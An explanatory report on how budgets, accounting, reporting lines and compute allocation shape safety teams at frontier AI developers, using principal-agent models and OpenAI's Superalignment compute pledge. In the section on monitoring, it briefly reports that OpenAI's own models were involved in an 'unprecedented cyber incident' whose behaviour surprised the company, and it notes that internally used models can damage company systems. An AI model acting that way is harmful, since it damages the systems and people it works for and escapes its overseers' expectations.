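# How organisational structure and budget control shape safety work at frontier AI developers

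## What safety work needs from the rest of the company

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best known in the West are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Safety work is the research, testing, safeguards, monitoring and security meant to prevent serious harm from a model. Most of it depends on other parts of the company for computing power, money, staff, time before a launch, and a say in whether the launch goes ahead.

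Computing power is the most expensive resource that safety work needs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55 per cent of its revenue, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). A safety team that asks for more chips is asking for a share of the company's largest expense, and it usually has to compete with teams that want the same chips to train new models or answer customers' requests.

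### From plan to release

A new model starts as a plan for a training run, which sets how many chips it will use, for how many weeks and on what data. Companies book much of their computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use. Each team gets a compute allocation, the share of the company's chips that it may use in a given period. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to get a project started, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report from early 2026. The report is about researchers in general, but safety researchers run experiments on the same kind of hardware. If the plan leaves safety researchers no share, they must later take chips that another team already has a use for.

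Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, which gives it most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers use examples and feedback to shape how it behaves, including what it helps with, what it refuses and whether it admits mistakes. Much safety work happens in post-training, where the safety team needs influence over the training methods as well as chips, because the same process has to make the model good at coding and other things customers pay for. Security staff have a stake in both stages because they guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and a thief who copies the weights has the model. Security concerns can also delay training. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing that it had delayed training a powerful new model for this reason, The Indian Express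 reported.

Employees often use a new model to write code or run experiments before any customer sees it. A model with access to the company's own systems can damage them even if the company never releases it. Safety staff therefore need records of what the model does and engineers to build tools that read those records. They also need the right to restrict the model's access, even when the colleagues who run those systems are eager to use the model.

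Testing for dangerous capabilities takes chips and calendar time, and the time is often harder to get. Testers write tasks that stand in for a real threat, such as breaking into a network or planning work on a pathogen. They give the model suitable tools, run it many times, and compare the results with the level of ability that the company has decided is a concern. Results from an early version of the model may not hold for the version that ships, so the most informative tests are those run between the last change to the model and the launch date. A product manager may have promised that date to customers months before.

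The last step is a release gate, a decision point that a model must pass before the company trains it further, uses it internally or sells it. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes Anthropic's process, drawing on the company's filing. Before each release, the Frontier Red Team analyses capabilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, giving it only to selected organisations for cybersecurity work (Financial Express, *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, 2026).

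Sharma, a member of an OECD expert group on AI risk, also imagines a harder case in which customers expect delivery, the company has reserved the computing capacity, the safety team wants more testing, sales wants the release, and the finance chief foresees a shortfall for the quarter. The case fairly illustrates why a safety team needs a say in the decision as well as resources, since it can have all the chips and testers it asked for and still only be giving advice.

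After release, someone still has to monitor how people use the model and how it behaves, which costs more as the number of users grows.

### Kinds of safety team, and what a product can pay for

Frontier AI developers usually have several safety teams, though outsiders tend to speak of "the safety team". A finance department can connect some of these teams to sales much more easily than others.

Product safeguards are the filters, refusals and account rules that stop a model from helping with, say, a biological weapon. They are the easiest safety work to connect to sales. A bank or a hospital may refuse to buy an assistant without them, so a company can treat them as part of the cost of making the product. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors about its guardrails and "trusted access" programmes, which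 are part of its effort to block misuse.

Security is partly like this. Customers want their data kept private and will go elsewhere if it leaks. But no customer is billed for protecting the weights against a foreign intelligence service, though the company gains from it and the public may gain more.

Funding for monitoring also depends on who uses the model. On a paid service, the company can include the cost of checking each request for misuse in the price. No customer pays for monitoring a model that only employees use. Monitoring also needs to catch problems other than customer misuse. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had been involved in an "unprecedented cyber incident", and its president, Greg Brockman, later told CNBC that the system's behaviour had surprised the company, according to Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits*.

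Dangerous-capability testing is tied to launches but only loosely to revenue. A company can count the tests as a cost of bringing a model to market, but finding nothing doesn't sell extra subscriptions, and a worrying result may delay sales. The cost of developing tests for abilities that no model has yet is even harder to assign to a launch or a source of revenue.

Alignment research is usually the hardest safety work to place within a company. It tries to make models, including ones more capable than today's, reliably do what their developers and users intend. The benefit may arrive years later or go to competitors who read the published work. Some alignment research does end up in products. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped develop "constitutional AI", a way of training models to follow a written set of principles, according to Mint's *IPO*. Anthropic uses the method to make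 the models it sells, but researchers can't count on such an outcome when they ask for next year's budget.

OpenAI once had separate teams for the safety of present and future models. In December 2023, its Safety Systems team worked to prevent misuse of existing models and products, while its Superalignment team worked on the safety of future superintelligent models, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in 2024. The two kinds of work were never fully separate. Johannes Heidecke, who ran Safety Systems from 2024 until July 2026, worked on alignment, reward rules for training and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Heidecke's team also built safeguards, according to News Anyway's *Brad Lightcap Leaves OpenAI Ahead of $852bn IPO Push*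 (2026). A product's budget could reasonably fund only some of the work of a team like this.

### Cost centres, profit centres and the people who run them

Companies use internal accounts to assign responsibility for revenue and costs. A cost centre is a unit that managers judge by its spending, because the accounts credit it with no revenue. A profit centre is a unit they judge by its revenue minus its costs. A profit-and-loss owner is the manager who is responsible for a product's revenue and costs and decides how to spend its budget.

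Suppose a small company called Tern sells one product, an AI assistant for hospitals, which brings in $100 million a year. Its safety team of twenty people costs $8 million, including computing. The finance chief can record that cost in two ways.

| $ million a year | Safety as overhead | Safety as a product cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant: revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Assistant: computing, sales and engineering | −60 | −60 |
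| Assistant: safety team | 0 | −8 |
| **Assistant's profit** | **40** | **32** |
| Central budget: research | −20 | −20 |
| Central budget: safety team | −8 | 0 |
| Central budget: finance and legal | −4 | −4 |
| **Tern's profit** | **8** | **8** |

Tern earns $8 million, and the same twenty people do the same work, whether safety is counted as overhead or as a product cost. If it is overhead, the team sits in the central budget with legal and finance, and the finance chief and chief executive decide its funding. The manager of the assistant reports a profit of $40 million whatever the team's size. If safety is a product cost, that manager reports $32 million and decides whether the team can hire another person. Until something went wrong, halving the team would raise the manager's reported profit to $36 million.

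Under the second method, people can also ask whether each of the twenty helps to sell the assistant. Hospitals ask for the filters, so the people who build them are easy to defend. The assistant's manager can see that the two researchers studying a model Tern has not built yet are not helping with sales. The safety team is not a profit centre in either column. It would become one only if Tern sold the team's work separately, for instance by charging hospitals for a monitoring service, and credited the team with the money.

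The arrangement depends on the organisation chart as well as the accounting. In a functional structure, a company groups people by expertise, with separate heads of research, engineering and finance. In a product-led structure, product managers set the priorities and dates for engineering and research. Tern could combine either structure with either method of accounting, and real companies mix them freely. Meta moved some way towards the product-led structure in 2024, when its chief product officer, Chris Cox, began overseeing FAIR, the company's long-term research laboratory. CNBC reported the change in May 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, in an article carried by NBC Los Angeles. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's commitment to FAIR remained strong.

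### The six companies in late 2026

Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive, but its president, Greg Brockman, oversees much of the business, including both products and computing. Brockman took over the ChatGPT product business after Fidji Simo's departure, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). He also runs the commercial side, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which relays reporting from The Verge. Denise Dresser lost her job as revenue chief in August, and Brockman made that decision, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. The head of the computing organisation also reports to him, according to India TV News' *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026).

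Mark Chen leads research at OpenAI, and Sarah Friar is finance chief. According to Stan, Chen told staff in July that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety, and the company named Saachi Jain interim head of Safety Systems. Accounts of who led that team differ slightly. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* describes Robinson, who left in October, as its leader, but also lists Heidecke as its head and describes Robinson's work as safety transparency, including the documents that OpenAI publishes about its models. OpenAI earns its own revenue, which was running at more than $40 billion a year in August by Parekh's figures.

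**Anthropic** also earns its own revenue. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. Kaplan is chief science officer, and another co-founder, Tom Brown, runs computing. Krishna Rao leads finance, with a staff of hundreds, according to Mint's *Who is Krishna Rao?*. That is a sizeable share of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, a headcount that the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* takes from the filing. The chief executive shares the final judgement on safety risk assessments with the Responsible Scaling Officer.

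SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired **xAI** in 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI infrastructure chief Katti to leave role and become adviser*. Unusually, the AI business rents computing power to a competitor. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with it over terms running into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times. xAI's own researchers and safety staff cannot use chips while they are rented out.

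The other three developers are part of much larger technology companies. Google merged its Google Brain research group into DeepMind in 2023 to form **Google DeepMind**, led by Demis Hassabis. In 2025, CNBC described it as the division leading Google's AI product development. Its models earn money largely through Google's other businesses, such as search and cloud computing. **Meta** reorganised again in mid-2025, creating Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, and still made nearly all its money from advertising at the time. **Microsoft** hired Mustafa Suleyman in 2024 to run its Microsoft AI division, while much of its income from AI came through its office software and cloud service. None of the three publishes the internal accounts that would show which manager's budget pays for safety work.

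## How control of revenue and budget changes the incentive to fund safety

Tern's product manager will be more tempted to cut the safety team if others would bear more of the damage from a failure. Economists have studied this sort of problem for decades, mostly among teachers, builders and salespeople. Much of their reasoning also applies to a company deciding how long to test an AI model.

### How long to test

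Suppose a company larger than Tern has a new model ready to sell. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each week of testing costs $20 million in lost revenue. If the company released the model untested, there would be a 10 per cent chance of a failure that costs society $5 billion. Each week of testing, together with the repairs that follow from it, removes about a quarter of the risk that remains. After t weeks the chance of failure is

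p(t) = 0.10 · e^(−0.3t)

The expected harm is this chance multiplied by $5 billion, which comes to $500 million with no testing at all. Adding the cost of delay gives the total expected cost, in millions of dollars:

C(t) = 20t + 500 · e^(−0.3t)

The first week of testing is a bargain, since it costs $20 million and cuts the expected harm by about $130 million. The seventh week cuts it by about $21 million and the eighth by only $16 million, so testing should stop towards the end of the seventh. The exact point is where a little more testing costs as much as the harm it prevents:

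20 = 150 · e^(−0.3t), so t = ln(7.5) / 0.3 ≈ 6.7 weeks

The 150 is 500 multiplied by 0.3. A manager who bore all the harm as well as the lost revenue would choose 6.7 weeks, at a total expected cost of about $201 million.

Now suppose the manager bears all the lost revenue but only a share s of the harm. The condition becomes

20 = 150 · s · e^(−0.3t), so t = ln(7.5s) / 0.3

If s is one fifth, the manager tests for 1.4 weeks. The manager need not be careless to stop then, because the second full week would cost the manager $20 million and save the manager about $19 million. Society's expected cost, however, rises to $360 million. If s is below 1/7.5, or about 13 per cent, even the first day of testing costs the manager more than it saves, so the manager releases the model untested.

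A safety reviewer may face the reverse problem. If everyone blames the reviewer for a failure, but the reviewer bears only a fifth of the cost of delay, the reviewer would stop when 4 = 150 · e^(−0.3t), which gives t = ln(37.5) / 0.3, or 12.1 weeks. A reviewer who bore none of the cost of delay would never have a reason to stop.

| Who decides (invented figures) | Weeks of testing | Chance of failure at release | Cost of delay, $m | Expected harm, $m | Total, $m |
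|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who bears all the harm | 6.7 | 1.3% | 134 | 67 | 201 |
| Manager who bears a fifth of the harm | 1.4 | 6.7% | 27 | 333 | 360 |
| Manager who bears less than about 13% | 0 | 10% | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Reviewer who bears all the harm, a fifth of the delay | 12.1 | 0.3% | 242 | 13 | 255 |

So product owners test too little, and reviewers who don't bear the cost of delay test too much. The manager who bears a fifth of the harm releases the model 5.4 weeks too early, and the reviewer who bears a fifth of the cost of delay releases it 5.4 weeks too late. The manager's mistake costs society about three times as much, because the early weeks of testing remove most of the risk. But excess testing can also be costly. Holding the model back for 25 weeks would lose $500 million in revenue, as much as the expected harm from releasing it untested.

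The example treats the company's lost revenue as a loss to society, which is only roughly right. Some customers would buy from a competitor in the meantime, and others would go without something worth more to them than its price. In practice, nobody knows how fast testing reduces the risk, and people who disagree about how long to test may only be disagreeing about that rate.

### How much of the harm falls on the product owner

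The manager may bear more than one fifth of the harm. A hospital that hears of a serious failure can cancel its contract, other customers may avoid the company's other products, and courts can order compensation. If the manager bore half of the harm in the example, testing would last 4.4 weeks and the total cost would be $221 million, only $20 million above the minimum.

Customers are best at punishing failures they can see. A bank will notice if its data leaks, but it may never learn that a stranger used the same model to plan an attack, and the victims of that attack may never have been customers. A manager can also bear much less of the loss from a failure than the company does. If a launch earns the manager a bonus this year and the failure comes three years later, the manager may have changed jobs before the company bears the loss.

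A company also can't pay more than it has, so once the possible harm exceeds that amount, any further increase gives the company no more reason to prevent it. Suppose the company in the example could pay at most $1 billion before going bankrupt. Even if a court held it responsible for all of a $5 billion harm, it would bear only a fifth of that, and it would test for 1.4 weeks. If the possible harm were $50 billion, the best testing time would rise to 14.4 weeks, but the company would still test for 1.4 because it would still have only $1 billion to lose.

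The largest AI developers could pay far more than $1 billion, so the limit matters to them mainly in the worst cases, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, which could cost more than any company could pay. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a legal argument that partly addresses this problem by making a superior liable too when a subordinate can't pay for the damage and the superior had direct power to intervene. This can make a parent company liable for damage its subsidiary caused, but the parent's money is also limited.

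### Why a safety bonus is hard to design

A company could try to correct the manager's incentives by paying for safety as well as for profit. But safety is harder to measure, because profit appears in the accounts every quarter and the result of good safety work is mostly that an accident doesn't happen. In the example, nine out of ten untested releases would go well, and the managers responsible would look no worse than those who had tested theirs.

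*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only some of a person's work. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, and written and spoken expression, which the tests don't measure.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee divides attention between tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus on whatever it can measure. If an hour of attention is equally tiring on every task, the employee will spend it where it earns most, so any bonus on measured work draws attention away from unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder working on someone's home. The owner can check whether the job finishes on time but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the unmeasured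 part is essential, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time. This result depends on people willingly doing some work without a bonus.

When the tasks compete less completely, some bonus may be worthwhile. Its size depends on

B₁ − k · B₂

where B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. The employer then scales the result down to allow for the risk that the employee bears when luck affects the measurement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an extra hour spent on sales is worth $300 to a company, an extra hour on testing is worth $450, and each hour on sales displaces 40 minutes of testing. The result is 300 − 300, and the best sales bonus is zero. A company that wants its product managers to look after safety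 may therefore need to weaken their profit bonuses, which few sales departments would welcome.

There is some evidence that companies behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on fast-food chains, where a franchisee typically kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while the manager of a near-identical chain-owned restaurant usually had no explicit incentive pay. They argue that chains avoid such incentives so that managers don't neglect the restaurant's long-term value. In electronics, companies tended to use their own salespeople rather than independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. None of this research is about safety, and fast-food managers get feedback much more often than someone guarding against a rare disaster.

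Another remedy in the same model is to divide the work between people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should give one person the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker incentives and a lighter workload. This is a fair argument for having safety staff whose pay doesn't depend on a product's sales. But in the model the employer can divide tasks freely, and Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that companies can't always separate quality from output. An AI company would struggle to do so in post-training, for example.

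Weaker incentives for output can also make a reviewer too cautious. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that someone who owns an asset may use it too cautiously or spend too much time caring for it, and they recommend stronger rewards for output to offset this. A reviewer who is held responsible only for failures has a similar reason to keep testing.

### What happens when the chief executive decides

If a product manager wants 1.4 weeks of testing and a reviewer wants 12.1, the chief executive could split the difference. In the example, this gives exactly the right amount, 6.7 weeks, but only because the manager and the reviewer each bear the same share, a fifth, of the cost they neglect. Once they know the chief executive splits the difference, both also have a reason to ask for a more extreme figure than they want.

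Milgrom and Roberts (1990) use the term "influence costs" for the waste that results when people inside an organisation spend time trying to sway its decisions for their own benefit, and distort or withhold information as they do so. Executives then make worse decisions. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which depends on the armed forces for information about military spending and can't separate rivalry between the services, personal ambition and real concern for national security. A chief executive faces much the same problem when a safety team warns of a disaster and a product manager warns of poor quarterly results, because either may be right and each gains from being believed.

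Milgrom and Roberts doubt that a chief executive can keep a promise to ignore all lobbying, because some of it will contain useful information that the executive will want to act on. Fixing budgets in advance is a firmer remedy. Some universities make each school responsible for its own revenue and spending, so professors have less to gain by complaining that another school is better funded. A safety team has no revenue of its own, so it would instead need a ring-fenced budget, meaning money or computing power that the managers whose work it checks can't move to another purpose.

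Milgrom and Roberts point out that fixed budgets also block transfers that would benefit the whole organisation. If safety researchers find something alarming in the middle of the year, they may need more chips than planned. In a quiet month, some of their chips may sit idle while customers wait.

Aghion and Tirole point to a different limit on the chief executive's power. They distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over it. In their model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects, but either may fail to learn the facts. If the superior learns them, she chooses the project she prefers. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she might pick something worse herself.

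If the superior learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate's proposal prevails in (1 − E) · e of cases. Suppose a chief executive has the formal right to decide every launch but learns enough to judge only one in five, while the product manager learns enough to judge nine in ten. The product manager then effectively decides 72 per cent of launches and the chief executive 20 per cent. In the other 8 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

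This result assumes that the subordinate's proposal is, on average, at least as good for the superior as doing nothing. That is reasonable for most business projects, but much less so for a model that might cause a catastrophe, where an executive who doesn't know the facts may do better to refuse. Whether executives refuse depends partly on how much they lose by waiting.

Aghion and Tirole also examine that pressure, using a model in which a superior investigates a proposal after receiving it and loses profit while the product is off the market. They find that when a better product will soon replace the proposed one, the superior investigates for less time and is more likely to approve the proposal unchecked. Having too many subordinates to supervise has a similar effect. They also suggest that division heads gained real authority when large American companies such as DuPont and General Motors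 created profit centres, because clearer figures for each division made it easier to reward its head for results. Similarly, a product manager with a good set of accounts may gain influence over a release even if the formal rules stay the same.

Giving safety staff a formal veto doesn't solve the problem if they depend on the product team for information, and it may make that information worse. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates whose aims differ sharply from their superior's tell the superior less, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule them. Product teams that expect a veto could behave in the same way. The model also implies that people investigate less when they expect someone to overrule them. This applies to product managers and equally to safety researchers whose warnings never change a launch.

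Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that formal authority inside an organisation stays at the top, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. On this view, a safety team's right to stop a release is a promise by the chief executive. Aghion and Tirole show that an executive might keep such promises because one who deals with many subordinates over the years can gain from a reputation for intervening only in important matters. But the launch of a company's main product is an important matter, so this restraint is weakest where a safety team would most need it.

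A parent company's promise of independence to a subsidiary can fail quickly. The conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and planned to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year, according to Milgrom and Roberts, it had lost 34 per cent of Houston's managers and 25 per cent of its exploration staff. Houston had paid large bonuses to key people, but a Tenneco executive said the company had to pay everyone by the same standard. Milgrom and Roberts think the most likely explanation is that Tenneco intervened too much, through both honest misjudgement and internal politics.

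### The case for a single owner

Lobbying, withheld information and vetoes become less of a problem if one person decides both when to release a product and how much to spend on making it safe. That person usually knows the product best. They are also clearly responsible if it fails, whereas splitting the decisions can leave it unclear whether to blame the manager who wanted an early launch or the reviewer who approved it.

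Holmstrom and Milgrom provide some formal support for this. In their model, an employer should never make two people jointly responsible for the same task. Rewarding someone for a task exposes that person to luck in how the employer measures it, and sharing the task exposes two people to that luck instead of one. Each task should therefore have one owner, but different tasks can have different owners. Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise separating easily measured work from other work, which is a reason not to give one person every task. A company could follow both pieces of advice by making the product manager solely responsible for sales and a safety chief solely responsible for testing, but it would still have to decide which of them sets the release date.

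Some safety work also ends up in the product, as constitutional AI did at Anthropic, and a product owner may see benefits that a separate department would miss. In the example, suppose each week of testing also fixed faults that would have cost the company $5 million in later sales. The manager who bears a fifth of the harm would then test for 2.3 weeks instead of 1.4, still far short of 6.7 weeks. Even this increase depends on the tests finding faults that customers care about.

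The case for a single owner is therefore weaker when more of the harm falls outside the company. If a product is unreliable but mainly annoys its users, the owner loses sales from most mistakes, and a separate reviewer may add more delay than protection. But when the risk is a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people, a single owner with full control is in the same position as the manager in the second row of the table.

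### Apple's single profit-and-loss account

Apple shows that a very large company can sell successful products without giving each one a profit-and-loss owner. When Steve Jobs returned in 1997, he dismissed the managers of its business units and grouped the whole company by expertise. Joel Podolny, the dean of Apple's internal university, described the system in Harvard Business Review, and MacRumors summarised his account in *Apple University Dean Shares Deep Dive Into Apple's Organizational Structure* (2020). Executives' bonuses depended on the whole company's results. Finance staff did not attend engineers' meetings about future products, and engineers took no part in pricing decisions.

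According to Stratechery's *Apple's Organizational Crossroads*, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told investors in about 2012 that the company had a single profit-and-loss account and did not worry about whether the iCloud or Siri teams made money. Only retail had a separate account. Stratechery argues that this arrangement helped Apple replace its own products. For example, Apple could more easily make the iPod obsolete with the iPhone after it removed the post of senior vice-president for the iPod. An AI company organised this way would have no manager whose personal results depended on releasing a particular model in a particular quarter, so engineers who wanted more time would face less opposition.

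Stratechery's main argument, made in 2016, is that Apple's structure no longer suited services such as iCloud and Apple Music. It blamed their weaknesses on a lack of accountability, since iPhone sales brought in money however good the services were. It recommended that Apple give the managers of services their own financial targets, as DuPont had done a century earlier. DuPont was organised by function when it moved from gunpowder into paint, and its sales staff were used to selling by the ton to armies rather than by the tin through shops. Its losses grew as it sold more paint, until it set up separate divisions with their own accounts. A centrally funded safety team could become complacent in the same way, with nobody checking whether its tests still find anything.

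Apple's structure also pushes decisions upwards. Only the chief executive oversaw design, engineering, operations, marketing and retail together for a main product, as MacRumors notes. Disputes between departments that a product manager would settle elsewhere can therefore reach the chief executive, and Aghion and Tirole's work suggests that an overloaded executive will approve many proposals without much investigation. Apple tried to limit this by expecting its leaders to know the details of their organisation three levels down, which is hard for someone running a company of that size.

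Even a chief executive with unlimited time would weigh the company's costs, not society's. If the company bears a fifth of the harm, a chief executive who considers only its profits will also choose 1.4 weeks of testing. Abolishing product-level accounts can stop one department from putting its own interests ahead of the company's, but it doesn't make the company weigh harm to outsiders.

John Ternus, who replaced Cook as Apple's CEO in September 2026, is already changing how the company works. He wants to remove layers of management between engineers and senior executives and release products throughout the year, according to Observer's *Apple CEO John Ternus Wants a Faster, Bolder $5 Trillion Empire* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Apple has also reduced some of the budget increases it had planned for 2027 and declined to comment on the changes, according to Constantin's *Apple’s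 new CEO cuts managers and budgets, Bloomberg reports* (2026). With fewer layers, an engineer's warning passes through fewer people, but the remaining executives will probably each have more to keep track of.

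## How computing power is divided between safety and other work

A ring-fenced budget for a safety team would have to cover chips as well as money, because a team at a frontier developer often can't use money to get more chips. A team that receives an extra $5 million may find that other people are already using every chip the company has. Renting chips elsewhere often doesn't help, because experiments on the company's newest model need its weights, and security staff have good reason not to let those be copied to another company's data centre.

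A small allocation can also be less useful than its size suggests. If an experiment needs 1,000 chips for a week, a team with 250 can run it in a month, but the model being studied may be on sale by then. The team can instead run the experiment on a smaller model, but the larger one may not behave the same way.

Computing power now also does some of the work that once required staff. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using AI coding agents that cost more than $600 a day at the prices outside customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. A safety researcher with a small computing allowance would be competing with colleagues who have several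 agents working at once.

### Who grants chips and who refuses them

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation (Kahn, 2024), describes two ways OpenAI teams could get chips. The company reassessed its compute budget every quarter and gave each team an allocation. A team with a new project between budgets could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute.

By late 2025 the reviews were more frequent. Mark Chen, the head of research, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that every one to two months he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, tried to understand each one, and then ranked them all. Chen said that people found creative ways to attempt "backroom deals" to get chips, and that the hardest part was telling people that the company couldn't fund their project for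 now.

If Chen and Pachocki spent a full 40-hour week on each review, every project would get eight minutes. They must therefore rely heavily on what project leaders and managers tell them, which probably gives those people much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. This may help a safety team that has a good advocate, but a team without one may get little computing power even if its work is good.

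Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called the allocation of compute the company's hardest problem. But in a September 2026 interview reported in Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), he said he tries to do as little of it as possible and leaves decisions about research compute to Chen or Pachocki. So the people who decide how many chips safety researchers get are also responsible for building better models. They are probably the best judges of which experiments are worth running, but they also lose out directly whenever chips leave the main research programme.

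Teams outside safety have also been refused computing power. Several people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times, in a February 2026 report carried by The Irish Times, that executives had often rejected requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or had granted too little to validate the research. Teams working on the image and video generators DALL-E and Sora felt neglected. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on AI reasoning, wanted chips and staff to study how a model could keep learning without forgetting what it already knew. The company's leaders turned him down, and he left in January after a stand-off with Pachocki.

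Chen rejected this picture. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that staff had started themselves. Both accounts could be true, because a company can use most of its chips for research and still concentrate them on one kind of model. People familiar with the Tworek dispute also said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach, so the refusal may have had more to do with scientific judgement than with ChatGPT's sales. An outsider would struggle to tell which reason mattered more, and the researcher whose request failed might too.

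### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher. The pledge looked like a ring-fenced budget at a company where other teams had to argue for chips every three months.

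Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to a fifth. Its chips came out of the regular quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, but others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published some work, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

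In November 2023, Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Altman as chief executive, then publicly regretted it when the staff rebelled. Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. Kahn's sources said Sutskever played no part in directing the team after November, and that nobody else on it had enough influence to win arguments about chips.

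Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after this. Leike gave a similar account under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the previous few months. Another source disagreed about the timing and told Kahn that the team had been short of chips from the start.

If the shortage became serious only after November, the pledge depended on Sutskever's standing with the other executives, much as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy would expect. But if it began in July, the pledge had little effect on the budget even when a co-founder with a board seat led the team. That would be worse for anyone who hopes to protect safety research by putting a powerful person in charge of it.

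Most of this evidence comes from people on the losing side of a budget dispute, who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn. After OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people, Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. This may partly explain the refusals, since executives who favour testing current models would not give many spare chips to a team studying future ones.

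### What 20 per cent could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20 per cent it had pledged to the team. The team could have received 20 per cent in each of the four years, or 5 per cent a year. It could also have received 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so later purchases did not count. Suppose a company makes the same four-year pledge when it has secured enough chips for 100 units of computing a year, and its capacity then doubles every year. It would use 1,500 units over the four years, but the pledge would apply only to the 400 units from the original chips.

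| Reading of the pledge (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's whole capacity | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 | 100% |
| 20% of current capacity | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the original base, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original base, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
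| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 | 1.3% |

Someone who heard "20 per cent of our compute" might expect 300 units, fifteen times as much as under the narrowest readings. The company could also keep the pledge with a smaller share of its computing by waiting. Twenty units would be a fifth of everything it had in the first year, but only 2.5 per cent of its computing in the fourth, even if it handed over all 20 at once.

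In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant the 20 per cent for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was still upholding the commitment. Altman said the same in public. The 2023 announcement gives this some support, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the 2023 pledge was for aligning superintelligent models, whereas the letter to the senators referred to AI safety in general, which could include the filters on ChatGPT. The letter also replaced the original four years with a "multi-year period".

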